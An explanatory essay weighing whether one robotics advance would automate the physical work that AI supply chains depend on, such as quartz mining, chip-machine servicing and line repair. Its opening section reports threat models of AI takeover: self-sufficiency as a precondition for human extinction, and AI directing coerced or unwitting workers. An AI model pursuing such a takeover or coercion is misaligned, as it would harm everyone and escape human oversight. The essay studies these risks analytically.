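# General-purpose robot dexterity and whether the remaining human tasks would be automated together

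## The argument and the terms it uses

General-purpose robot dexterity is a robot's ability to handle many kinds of object, in places not arranged for it, about as well as a person can with two hands. Roboticists have worked towards it for decades, usually for factories, warehouses and homes. More recently, it has also come up in discussions of how long AI systems will need people. AI software runs on chips in data centres. These depend on mines, chip factories, power plants and a lot of repair work, much of which people still do by hand.

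One view is that these jobs have not been automated because they all require the same capability, which robots lack. If so, a single advance in robotics could automate most of them at about the same time, and AI's reliance on human labour would end abruptly. Sceptics answer that splicing cable in a crawl space, servicing a chip-making machine and working a quartz mine have too little in common to be automated together.

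### Self-sufficient AI

The term "self-sufficient AI" for the end point of this process comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Cotra (2026) proposed it in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence", a term she considers too vague to argue about. She means a set of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The set is self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even after the sudden death of every human.

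This requires growth as well as upkeep, so a data centre that ran unattended for ten years on a store of spare parts would not qualify. For upkeep, robots would have to repair the power supply and the buildings before they decay. Growth might at first need only better software, so that more copies of the AI systems fit on the same chips, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. After that the AI systems would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would need new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short.

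The definition also depends on what robots are doing, not only on what they could do. Suppose people still run a power plant that an AI system could run through robots. Cotra counts the system as dependent on those people, because if they died, it might lose power before it could build the robots it needed.

She is interested in the milestone because of the risk of an AI takeover. AI systems that killed everyone while they still needed people would also destroy themselves, so self-sufficiency looks like a precondition for a takeover that leaves no humans alive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, arrived at much the same condition after his team set out to show that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. As he reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they concluded that an AI would need four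 things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the physical systems that would do the killing, enough human help and concealment along the way, and the ability to carry on without human support.

The condition applies to extinction and not to loss of control, so AI's dependence on human labor would at most keep it from eliminating people. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in charge while people still did key physical tasks for them, either under coercion or without knowing who they were working for. In a reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory adds that an AI that had already taken control would have no reason to hurry.

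Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker ones may matter more for policy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the magazine Asterisk, she gives the example of an AI population sustained by a thousand people who do unskilled physical work, wearing cameras on their heads and taking directions from the AI through earpieces. Such milestones vary in how many people the AI needs and how much those people must know. A thousand labourers who follow instructions are much easier to replace than a thousand semiconductor engineers. Cotra cares about the number because, once it falls to hundreds or thousands, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough for a takeover. Lee agrees that directed labour could suffice a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he thinks it would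 take far more than a thousand workers.

A later post by Cotra in Planned Obsolescence grades the milestones by what would happen to output if the people left. An industry reaches "adequacy" when its machines can produce anything on their own. Farming has not reached it, because every tractor would stop without people. At "parity", removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner is now a hindrance. Bare self-sufficiency is near the bottom of this scale, so an industry could reach it while still employing many people because they made it faster or cheaper, and outsiders might not notice. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which nobody can be sure how replaceable the remaining workers are.

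### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck, or weakest link, is a task without which a whole process stops, however well the other tasks go. Quartz production in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, is a real example. Two companies there, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, supply about 95% of the world's ultra-high-purity quartz, according to Semiconductor Digest. Manufacturers make the quartz into crucibles, which hold molten silicon. They grow ingots from the silicon and cut them into the wafers used to make nearly all chips.

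The remains of Hurricane Helene struck Spruce Pine in late September 2024. The mines and plants came through fairly well. Sibelco's *Progress with Spruce Pine Recovery Activities* reported only minor damage and called the return of electricity crucial to a restart. Both operations stayed closed, in a region with power and water outages and washed-out roads, according to *North Carolina quartz mines report minor damage from floods* (Doyle, 2024). Sibelco was producing again about two weeks after the storm, according to ABC News' *North Carolina maker of high-purity quartz back operating post-Helene*. Stockpiles help such a supply chain withstand a short stoppage. Ed Conway, who wrote a book on raw materials, told Axios in *Helene took out an N.C. town the entire tech world relies on* (2024) that the industry could bear a few weeks of shutdown but that a longer one might mean a crisis.

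A self-sufficient AI would need a quartz mine, a chip factory, a power plant to supply them both, and a crew to clear the road and rehang the power line after a storm. If robots could do everything except the crew's work, the AI would still depend on a human crew, even though line repair is a tiny part of all the labour involved. The share of tasks that robots have taken over is therefore a poor guide to when dependence on people ends.

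### Dexterity, unstructured settings and Moravec's paradox

Dexterous manipulation means moving, orienting, joining or deforming objects while controlling contact and force, as human hands do. To unlock a door, for example, a person picks the key off a table, turns it between the fingers until the teeth face the right way, feels the tip enter the slot, and twists hard enough to move the bolt without bending the key.

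Roboticists often use the phrase more narrowly, for hands with several fingers. The usual alternative is a parallel-jaw gripper, which has two flat fingers that open and close. Grippers remain common because they are simple to control and hold things reliably (Song, Chen and colleagues, *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, 2025). A hand with many joints can turn an object within its grasp and use tools, but controlling it means choosing among far more possible movements, and it needs better sensing and training data. Grippers can still do some work that seems to need a hand with several fingers. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence reports that it got a gripper robot to use a key. The robot could not peel an orange without a tool, and its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. The argument about AI's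 reliance on people depends on whether a robot can do the work, whatever hand, gripper or other attachment it uses.

An unstructured setting is a place that nobody has arranged for the machine, where objects, layout and conditions vary. Putting away the dishes in a friend's kitchen is unstructured work because the drawers are unfamiliar and every load is different. In a factory welding station, the same part arrives in the same position every time, but people have to work to create that order. Lee points out that a simple robot bolted to the floor can often do 90% of a task if a person brings the box of parts and sets it down beside the machine. This kind of automation leaves people with the least orderly part of the job.

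Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find hard are often easy for computers, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example that most people cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads but can immediately draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

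Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had a very long time to refine movement and perception, and very little to refine abstract thought. Physical Intelligence adds that people cannot put into words how they scrub a greasy pan, so programmers cannot write the skill as code, and the web contains little text from which a model could learn it. On this account, the difficulty comes from a shortage of data and would ease with more of it.

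The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox is true at all. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he objects that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so the tasks that remain will seem to show an inverse relation. This is a good objection to the strong form of the paradox, on which human ease predicts machine difficulty. It is a much weaker objection to Erdil's form, which claims only that the two kinds of difficulty are largely unrelated. Narayanan also warns against taking comfort from the paradox about robots. Computer vision was once a standard example of a problem that would stay hard, but deep learning brought a sudden improvement around 2012. Neither form of the paradox settles whether physical tasks will be automated together once their automation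 begins.

### How robots learn

The oldest way to make a robot act is to program its motion. An engineer sets the start and end positions, and software fits a smooth curve between them for the joints to follow. Song and colleagues note that this method is cheap and common in repetitive industrial work but adapts badly when conditions change.

Learning methods replace the fixed motion with a policy, a function that takes in what the robot senses and returns its next action. In imitation learning, the policy is learned from examples, which a person often supplies by teleoperation (controlling the robot remotely). A computer records what the robot sensed at each moment and what the person made it do. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, then adjusts the policy to match the person's actions as closely as possible. Formally, training seeks the policy π that minimises the average of L(π(s),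 â), where s is the situation, â is the person's action, and L measures the gap between the policy's action and the person's. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robotics library, says this approach removes the need to define success as a number and reduces risky exploration by the robot. Teleoperation also helps diagnose failures. If a person can do a job through the robot's body but the robot's own policy cannot, the body is good enough and the software is at fault.

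Reinforcement learning needs a numerical definition of success, called the reward. The robot tries actions, and training changes the policy to raise the expected value of Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ), where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in situation sₜ at step t, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A robot can find movements this way that no one demonstrated, but it may need a huge number of attempts, which take time and break parts on a real machine. Engineers therefore often train the policy in simulation and then move it to the physical robot, where friction and soft materials may behave differently. *Concurrent Prehensile and Nonprehensile Manipulation* (2026) names this approach and imitation as the two typical ones for many-fingered hands.

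A more recent approach is to build a robot foundation model. Developers train one model on broad data, typically from many tasks, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Physical Intelligence taught its model the key, the greasy pan and other household tasks this way, with under nine hours of data for most of them. The robot succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A model that had seen images and text but lacked the earlier robot training succeeded at none of the tasks, so the broad training helped. The robot still needed new examples for each job.

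Developers hope such models will transfer, meaning that they will succeed on objects, places, tasks or robot bodies that were absent from training. But Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) stress in *Teach and Grow* that robotics has nothing like the enormous body of text from which language models learned, so developers must achieve generality through physical interaction, which costs far more.

### Four premises and a conclusion

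With these terms the argument for an abrupt end to AI's reliance on people runs as follows.

1. Most of the physical work that people still do for AI systems and their supply chains needs dexterous manipulation in unstructured settings.
2. That dexterity is one capability, a common factor behind many tasks, and not a collection of separate skills.
3. It will arrive through a general advance, such as a robot foundation model whose skills transfer widely, and not one trade at a time.
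4. Once capable robots exist, companies will build and deploy them quickly.

Therefore there will be a sharp threshold, meaning a short interval in which the number of people the AI systems need falls from many to none.

In her debate with Lee, Cotra makes versions of most of these claims, although she expects an ambiguous period, which fits awkwardly with a sharp threshold. Any one of the premises can be false even if the others are true.

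Much of the remaining work may depend on skills other than dexterity. Lee mentions the unwritten knowledge of the technicians who keep a particular chip-making machine properly adjusted. If a job depends on such knowledge, a dexterous robot could take over the lifting and fitting without replacing the technician.

The term "dexterity" may also cover many separate skills. Folding wet cloth, seating a connector by touch and freeing a seized bolt all fit the definition, yet a robot could master one without getting much better at the others. If so, robots would take over different trades at different times, possibly years apart.

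Even a single capability can arrive slowly. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving car software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. If robot hands improve in the same way, jobs that tolerate an occasional dropped part will be automated before jobs in which one slip ruins a machine.

Good robots may also exist for years before there are enough of them. Six years before the debate, Lee watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Cotra expects the AI industry to adopt new automation within a couple of years of it becoming possible, because AI companies are already trying to automate themselves.

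If any of these premises fails, reliance on people could still end, but more gradually. It could also end abruptly without dexterous robots. Cotra takes seriously the possibility that very advanced AI would skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves.

The argument also has a gap. Its first premise is about most of the work, but its conclusion is that the AI systems will need no people at all. If there are even a few necessary jobs that the new robots cannot do, those jobs are bottlenecks, and people remain indispensable until the AI systems can automate the jobs, redesign them or do without them.

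## The case that one robotics advance would automate many tasks together

Ajeya Cotra expects physical work to be automated in the same pattern as mental work, first one task at a time and then many together. In her debate with Lee, she points out that people automated the easier mental tasks separately. They wrote down the algorithm for arithmetic and built programs for chess and some kinds of search that could do nothing else. Coding, conversation, essay writing and history questions came later and, in her words, "all in a mush around the same time", because developers trained general models on a very broad range of text instead of running a separate project for each task.

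According to Cotra, machines took over some physical tasks in the 1700s and 1800s and others in the 1950s, usually with equipment built for one job. Self-driving cars are halfway between that equipment and general-purpose robots. They can handle a wide range of streets, but they can only drive, and they often have special-purpose parts such as a route planner. A self-sufficient AI would still need much more varied work done, including new jobs as they come up. Cotra thinks this requires general-purpose robots, and she considers it a big deal that developers have begun to train robots by imitation and reinforcement learning.

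Even for mental work, "around the same time" meant a few years, and the first versions were poor. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that early coding assistants tried to complete a single function and got perhaps half of it right. They wrote most of a change to a program only later. If physical work follows the same course, robots will attempt many jobs before they do any of them reliably.

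Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AI systems could probably keep running and growing for centuries. She thought AI might even become self-sufficient within five years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

Her forecast rests on the expectations that companies will automate the physical side of AI production in parallel with the software and that AI will become much more intelligent overall. The forecast also includes the chance of tiny self-replicating machines, so her odds for the robot route alone can be no higher than her overall odds. If general-purpose robotics stagnated completely over the next couple of years, she would expect that route to take longer. She would also forecast slower progress if machines of any kind did not take over more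 of the work in chip and power production.

### From remote work to robots

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without starting from robots. Damon Binder is a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. In August 2026, he thought existing systems were not close to it.

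An AI that could do every job a person can do remotely would need a good grasp of the physical world, because some of those jobs demand it. An animator has to know how a coat swings when its wearer turns, and a mechanical engineer has to predict how a part will behave under load. Binder says the full range of remote work requires real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning, which means learning on the job.

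Operating a machine draws on the same abilities as remote work. People already perform surgery and build underwater structures with remotely controlled machines. The operator gets a picture and a set of controls, and engineers could give an AI the same. So an AI that had mastered all remote work could learn to run most machines, once it had the actuators (the motors and arms that turn its commands into movement).

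Large models may be too slow to adjust a grip as an object begins to slip. Binder's answer is to separate high-level control, which language models increasingly provide, from quick, low-level movements. Language models already run robot arms and fly drones. For the low-level movements, developers apply the training methods used for language models to recordings of people teleoperating robots. Robots trained this way can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

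Skilled trades also involve tacit knowledge, which people cannot put into words. Remote jobs involve a lot of it too, so an AI able to do all of them would already be good at acquiring it. Human apprentices each have to learn a trade from the beginning, but once one model has learned a skill, its owner can copy the model to every robot with a suitable body. When Lee brings up the technicians who keep chip-making machines running, Cotra replies that companies could train AI systems on the technicians' work, because replacing them would be profitable. Alternatively, she says, the AI systems could be intelligent enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

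Copying a skill to many robots works best for the parts that are the same everywhere, such as how to turn a valve without stripping its thread. A robot running a chipmaking machine would still have to learn on site which settings keep that machine from spoiling wafers, because the same settings may be useless on the machine next to it.

Binder's inference also depends on what counts as remote work. If it includes steering a surgical robot or an excavator from another room, an AI that can do all remote work can operate machines by definition. The inference is open to doubt if remote work means office work, which doesn't require physical skills such as catching a slipping glass. The laundry robots show that the training methods carry over from language to movement. They are weaker evidence that an AI able to do office work could also control a robot, since developers had to record people controlling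 robots to teach that skill.

### Intelligence as the common factor

Cotra's analogy and Binder's argument both imply that many physical tasks will become automatable at about the same time, but the common factor in Binder's is general intelligence rather than dexterity. Binder's argument is much harder to refute by pointing to the variety of the tasks, because it requires only that one learner can pick them all up. Even if folding wet cloth and freeing a seized bolt are separate skills, people learn both with the same brain, and an electrician could have become a quartz miner.

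If Binder is right, the present state of robotics is weak evidence of when physical work will be automated. Robots could stay clumsy until AI can do nearly all remote work, and then improve very quickly. The amount of remote work AI can do unaided would therefore be a better indicator than how fast robots can fold shirts.

Production could also come to require less dexterity. Binder notes that it requires dexterity today because people designed every process around workers with hands. A machine does not need to hold a power tool and pull its trigger, because engineers can bolt the tool to its arm. An AI able to do an engineer's job could help redesign work to avoid difficult tasks, which a robot with dexterity alone could not do.

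One advance would not necessarily automate all the tasks at the same moment, because a single learner would still need practice in each trade, and some trades offer fewer chances to practise than others. Binder also allows that some tasks may be harder to automate. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He thinks somebody would probably have worked out how to automate the rest by then.

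This is a good answer to the worry that a few hard-to-automate tasks would prevent rapid growth. It is much weaker on self-sufficiency, because an economy that has grown twentyfold by moving its workers into the last twentieth of the tasks still needs those workers as much as before. To stop relying on people, it would have to automate those tasks too, and Binder offers only the expectation that a way to do so would be found in time.

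### Brains and bodies

Cotra and Binder both assume that poor control limits robots more than poor bodies do. Cotra only leans towards this view, but Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, holds it firmly. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, he says intelligence has always been the bottleneck in robotics. His main evidence is that more than ten years ago, robots could already clean a whole house when a person operated them remotely. He says even simple grippers could have chopped vegetables if something intelligent enough had directed them. He thinks better hands raise the limit of what a robot could do, but software does not yet make full use of simple robots.

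Binder also notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But those industrial arms lacked vision and intelligence, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense.

Better software may also allow robots to use less precise hardware. Levine gives the example of a factory robot that repeats a fixed motion, which must be very precise because the robot can't correct its errors. A robot that monitors its own work can correct small errors, so it can use cheaper parts. The research robot Levine used in 2014 cost $400,000, while the arms his company was using in 2025 cost about $3,000 each. The prices are not directly comparable because the older machine was a complete mobile robot with two arms. Larger production runs and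 better manufacturing also account for part of the drop.

The teleoperated successes that Hausman cites are mostly household chores, and they provide little evidence about work in a flooded trench or behind a panel where the operator cannot see. Levine says current AI does not yet push the hardware to its limits, so nobody knows where those limits are. There is a separate dispute over whether robots need much better hands and a sense of touch.

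### Who would pay to automate small trades

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, said that a company has a clear incentive to train robots for one valuable step in chip-making. But chips also depend on thousands of components and materials further up the supply chain, and automating many of these would earn much less money. Cotra replied that general-purpose robotics would do most of this work, so nobody would need a separate project for each component.

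Until now, robotics has needed those separate projects. Levine says in TWIML's *The Robots are Coming* that anyone who wants to tackle a new application has to start a company or a research lab around it. Suppose 200 people in the world repair a certain kind of furnace, and each costs an employer $60,000 a year. Replacing all of them would save $12 million a year, which is far too little to support a robotics company that must spend $300 million on development. But if a general robot were already on sale and adapting it to repair furnaces cost $2 million, the savings would cover the adaptation in two months, leaving aside the price of the robots.

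More generally, let S be the amount automation would save in one trade over the life of the robots. A specialised robot is worth developing only if S > D, where D is its full development cost. With a general robot, the condition becomes S > A, where A is the cost of adapting it to the trade, as long as all the trades together pay for the general model. Rare jobs at the far end of the supply chain could then be worth automating even if the savings from each would not cover a separate research programme.

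Binder's estimate of the return on a common job shows why investors might pay for the general model. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour costing $30 an hour and worked around the clock would earn back its price in about a thousand hours, or six weeks. The estimate assumes the robot is as fast as a person, and it leaves out the cost of repairs and of running the AI.

Cotra also argues that AI companies could enter industries that are slow to automate and do the work themselves. Lee questions whether this would be as profitable as it looks, even in chip factories, because replacing the workers would save their wages but might not make the factory run faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee accepts that more factories would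 be profitable but suspects that a shortage of expertise, rather than of manual labor, is holding them up.

The incentive argument is persuasive, but it depends on A, the cost of adapting the general model to each job. Adaptation can be cheap when the work is light and failures do no harm, as with Physical Intelligence's household tasks. A job on a high-voltage line might require special tools, safety approval and long practice at the site, even with a very good general model. If the rare jobs tend to be like this, people will keep doing some of them for a long time because employing them will be cheaper than adapting a robot.

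### How far robots can follow language models

Some roboticists expect robots to develop through the same stages as language models, which first learned to predict text, then trained on examples of useful work, and then moved to reinforcement learning. Jim Fan of Nvidia calls this "the great parallel", according to the software company Daft. Vedder predicts the same sequence in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* and places today's robots somewhere in the imitation phase that language models went through before 2024.

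Broad pretraining carries over well to robotics, partly because robots can use the language models themselves. Physical Intelligence built its robot model on an open language model from Google that could already interpret images, and added a component that produces movements. The robot therefore starts with some general knowledge. Levine gives the example of a sign warning of a slippery floor. A current model can predict what might happen to someone who walks across, which no self-driving car could have done in 2009.

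Levine also thinks that robots will recombine what they have learned. A language model can write a recipe in the phonetic alphabet used in dictionaries because it has learned about recipes and the alphabet separately, even though it has probably never seen a recipe written that way. One of his company's robots accidentally picked up two shirts, began folding the first, and threw the second back in the bin when it got in the way. Another stood a shopping bag upright after it fell over. Nobody deliberately taught either response, though Levine supposes that someone may have picked up a bag while recording the training data. In Invest Like the Best's *Building LLMs for the Physical World* (2026), he argues that a system that learns from many robots and tasks may scale better than a set of narrow specialists.

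Robots have no equivalent of the web to supply free training data. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large model that handles text and images. The largest set of teleoperation data reported when he wrote amounted to about one year. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots but doubts that it will happen soon.

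Activant Capital, an investment firm, reports that in November 2025 Generalist AI released a robot model trained on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation, or about 31 years. That much data would cut Goldberg's ratio from 100,000 to about 3,200. If the total grew tenfold every year, it would reach 100,000 years in about three and a half years; if it only doubled each year, it would take nearly twelve. Levine's estimate of the gap was far smaller. He put his company's data at between a tenth and a hundredth of what developers use to train models on text and images together. The two men measure different things, and Levine admits that nobody knows how much data a general robot needs. He cares more about how much it takes to get robots into useful work, because from then on they collect data while they work.

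Ambi's sorting machines gathered 22 years of data in four years while handling over 100 million packages. Hausman says collecting data this way has a negative cost because customers pay for the work. But robots gather data only on jobs they can already do, and Goldberg expects them to spread gradually from each job to similar ones. Hausman's colleagues also found that more data of the same kind stopped helping after a while, so thousands more hours of data on sorting parcels may do little to help a robot splice cable.

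The other possible sources of data are human video and simulation. Vedder reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, learned partly from first-person video and partly from teleoperation, and can carry out basic tasks on robots without further training. This suggests that general models can absorb physical data. The optimists disagree about simulation. Vedder is confident that the best approach will be to base simulations on the real world, train in them with reinforcement learning, and then return to the physical robot. Hausman observes that simulation has worked for walking, where a robot mainly needs an accurate model of its own body, but much less well for manipulation, where the simulation must also include every object the robot touches. His colleague Tobi Springenberg mentions a delivery of badly perforated cardboard that made two boxes stick together, a detail that a tidy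 simulation would not have included.

Robots' mistakes also do more damage. A language model can get a million sums wrong during training without breaking anything. Levine replies that mistakes are easier to recover from in manipulation than in driving. Most parents would let a child try to wash the dishes alone, but not learn to drive alone. When a robot misfolds a shirt, it can easily see the mistake, fix it and learn from it. This reply applies much less well to work on a power line or a machine full of half-finished chips, and Levine concedes that some manipulation is safety-critical. For such work, he hopes that general knowledge will let robots foresee mistakes without having to make them.

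The evidence that fits least well with a common factor comes from Physical Intelligence itself. One of its robots pressed coffee grounds much too hard until people fixed the problem with 30 to 50 corrections. Springenberg told Sequoia Capital's interviewer that this did not make the robot any better at folding boxes, though the same method would work for boxes with another batch of corrections. He expects learning to carry over more between similar movements as the models grow, and Hausman says that broader pretraining already makes new tasks easier to add. Still, if tasks share a method of learning but not the skill itself, robots could take them over in quick succession, but someone would have to supply the corrections for each.

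Levine's own forecast fits that picture better than it fits a sharp threshold. In 2025 his median estimate was that a robot able to run a household by itself was five years away. When Patel suggested that such a robot could also do most blue-collar work, Levine declined to say how much of it robots would be doing by then. He compared them to coding assistants, which did not replace programmers all at once, and said he expected people to give robots more to do as they improved, so that a robot might start by making coffee and eventually run the coffee shop.

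## The case that the remaining tasks are too varied to fall together

In his debate with Cotra, Timothy Lee agrees that robots will do more and more of the work, but disagrees about what happens to the rest. He thinks companies will mostly buy specialised machines, such as an arm bolted to a factory floor or a self-driving truck, because these cost less and work more efficiently than humanoid robots. He expects the machine to do 95% to 99% of the job and a person to do the remainder, such as repairing the arm when it breaks or unloading the truck. Companies will then grow by adding more machines and more people.

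On this view, people and robots are complements, meaning each makes the other more useful. Output could grow enormously, as in Binder's twentyfold example, while people were still needed.

The remaining work is also spread across many places. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable, and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. If AI systems need a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine, ready to do whatever the machines there cannot, so a small group of helpers living in one place could not do all these jobs.

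Tasks done in many places are not always varied, though. Dirty dishes are spread over a billion kitchens, but washing them is much the same problem everywhere. A robot that could replace cable on one telephone pole could probably do it on many others. Distance makes robots slower to deploy, but tasks will be automated at different times only if they need different abilities.

Lee gives less than a 10% chance that AI will become self-sufficient within twenty years, and a 10% or 20% chance that it never will. His median of fifty years is a judgement based on his reporting about self-driving cars and pavement delivery robots, from which he learned that machines in the physical world take longer than people expect.

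### Starship and Waymo

The Starship robot that Lee saw at George Mason University in Virginia was a box on wheels that drove at four miles an hour. It worked well, and he doesn't think it needed a major hardware breakthrough to spread. He can't say exactly why it spread so slowly, but he suspects that the company had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people had to maintain them, and that the profit on each delivery was small.

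Starship has since left that market, announcing in June that it would close its American campus services and concentrate on groceries and hot food in cities (Starship Technologies, 2026). It had more than 3,000 robots in eight countries and had made over 10 million deliveries. In Finland, it said, its robots made about one in five grocery deliveries. But in August it withdrew from the English city of Sheffield after five months, saying that a pilot had ended and it was reviewing the results, according to Retail Gazette's *Starship Technologies delivery robots pulled from Sheffield after five-month trial* (2026). Robots still deliver food at George Mason University because a competitor, Avride, took over there, as Woolsey (2026) reports in *New brand of delivery robots takes over George Mason University's Fairfax campus*.

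Starship's chief executive, Ahti Heinla, explained the move in Food On Demand's *Starship CEO Explains Decision to Halt U.S. University Operations*: "The robots transfer; the operational model does not." Campus work is seasonal and depends on contracts with universities, while grocery delivery runs all year and needs different infrastructure and partners. This supports Lee's view that a working robot spreads one market at a time, but not the view that each market needs a different robot, since Starship planned to move over 1,200 robots from campuses to grocery work.

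Waymo grew faster. *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh) reports a rise from 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. Waymo wrote in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to a million a week by the end of 2026, but it will probably miss that. On 17 November a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million", according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. FutureSearch nevertheless believes ridership has grown since March, because the fleet and its mileage have.

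Waymo's cars have recently had trouble in places where people had changed the road. California's vehicle regulator barred them from freeways on 11 November after they repeatedly drove into construction zones. The regulator called this "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Days later, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

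Waymo's staff also still help the cars remotely. They did so about 162,000 times in California between July and September, or about four times per hundred rides, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. These helpers fit Lee's description of a person doing the last few per cent, but they can work in an office far from the car. An AI could plausibly take over their job before any robot could change the car's tyres.

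Neither company's robots have hands, so their history provides little evidence about whether dexterity is a single capability, though it provides more about reliability and deployment. Waymo spent many years making its software good enough, then expanded tenfold in under two years. The early progress was slower than Cotra's forecast would suggest, and the later expansion was faster than Lee's would suggest.

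### What "dexterity" combines

The sceptics' case is stronger when it concerns the work itself. A physical job can demand precision, force, touch without sight, handling flexible materials, tool use, mobility, fault diagnosis, and endurance in dirt and weather. Diagnosis and endurance are not strictly dexterity, but a robot without them could not take over the job.

Existing machines often meet one of these demands and fail another. An industrial arm can return to the same point within a fraction of a millimetre but cannot climb into an attic. An excavator is strong but cannot strip a wire. Strength and fine control are hard to combine even in a robot hand. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* cites a payload of four kilograms for the Shadow hand, an intricate five-fingered robot hand, whereas an average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand. Touch may be even harder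 to reproduce. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robots lack the sensors even to record what a human hand feels.

The table gives examples of each demand in three jobs that AI systems depend on.

| Demand | Electrician rewiring an old building | Miner keeping a quartz mine running | Technician servicing a chip-making machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Setting a wire under a small screw | Lining up a conveyor roller | Fitting a seal without scratching the metal around it |
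| Force | Pulling stiff cable round a bend | Prying a jammed rock out of a crusher | Tightening bolts evenly so that a ceramic part does not crack |
| Touch without sight | Guiding cable through a closed wall | Finding a loose bolt behind a guard | Plugging in a connector at the back of a cabinet |
| Flexible materials | Cable and insulation | Torn conveyor belts and hydraulic hoses | Rubber seals and thin tubing |
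| Tool use | Drill, wire stripper, voltage tester | Wrench, pry bar, cutting torch | Torque wrench, leak detector |
| Mobility | Ladders, attics and crawl spaces | Mud, steep ramps and metal stairs | Flat floors with narrow gaps between machines |
| Diagnosis of faults | Working out why a circuit breaker keeps tripping | Recognising a worn bearing by its noise | Tracing flaws in wafers to one part or setting |
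| Endurance | Dust and summer heat | Grit, rain and vibration | Long shifts without shedding particles |

All three workers use touch, tools and judgement, but each of these can involve very different problems from job to job. The miner needs a lot of force and can be rough, while the technician has to stop before something expensive breaks. A robot for the mine must keep dirt out of its joints, and a robot for the chip factory must not release any into the air. One design might meet both requirements, but a manufacturer would have good reasons to build two designs.

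Most of these jobs also require several skills in a single action. An electrician feeding flexible cable through a wall can't see the end of it and has to judge from the resistance whether it has caught on a nail or reached a bend. A robot trained separately to push, to feel and to handle cable might still be bad at doing all three at once.

A robot can take over a job only when it meets all of that job's demands, so a long list of demands does not by itself show that the jobs will be automated at different times. If reliable touch without sight is the last demand to be met in all three jobs, they could be automated together, even though they differ in many other ways. If the mine has to wait for tougher joints and the chip factory for better diagnosis, they could be automated years apart. The sceptics' case therefore depends on the final obstacle differing between jobs, and nobody can yet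 say what it will be in most of them.

### Knowledge that is not in the textbooks

For the chip technician, the final obstacle to automation may be tacit knowledge rather than dexterity. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. They would lack the tacit knowledge of thousands of people in Taiwan who each look after particular machines.

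The billions of people left in this thought experiment already have excellent manual dexterity. If they would still need decades, a robot with perfect dexterity could not run a chip factory either, at least at first. But "decades" is Lee's guess, and he says he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

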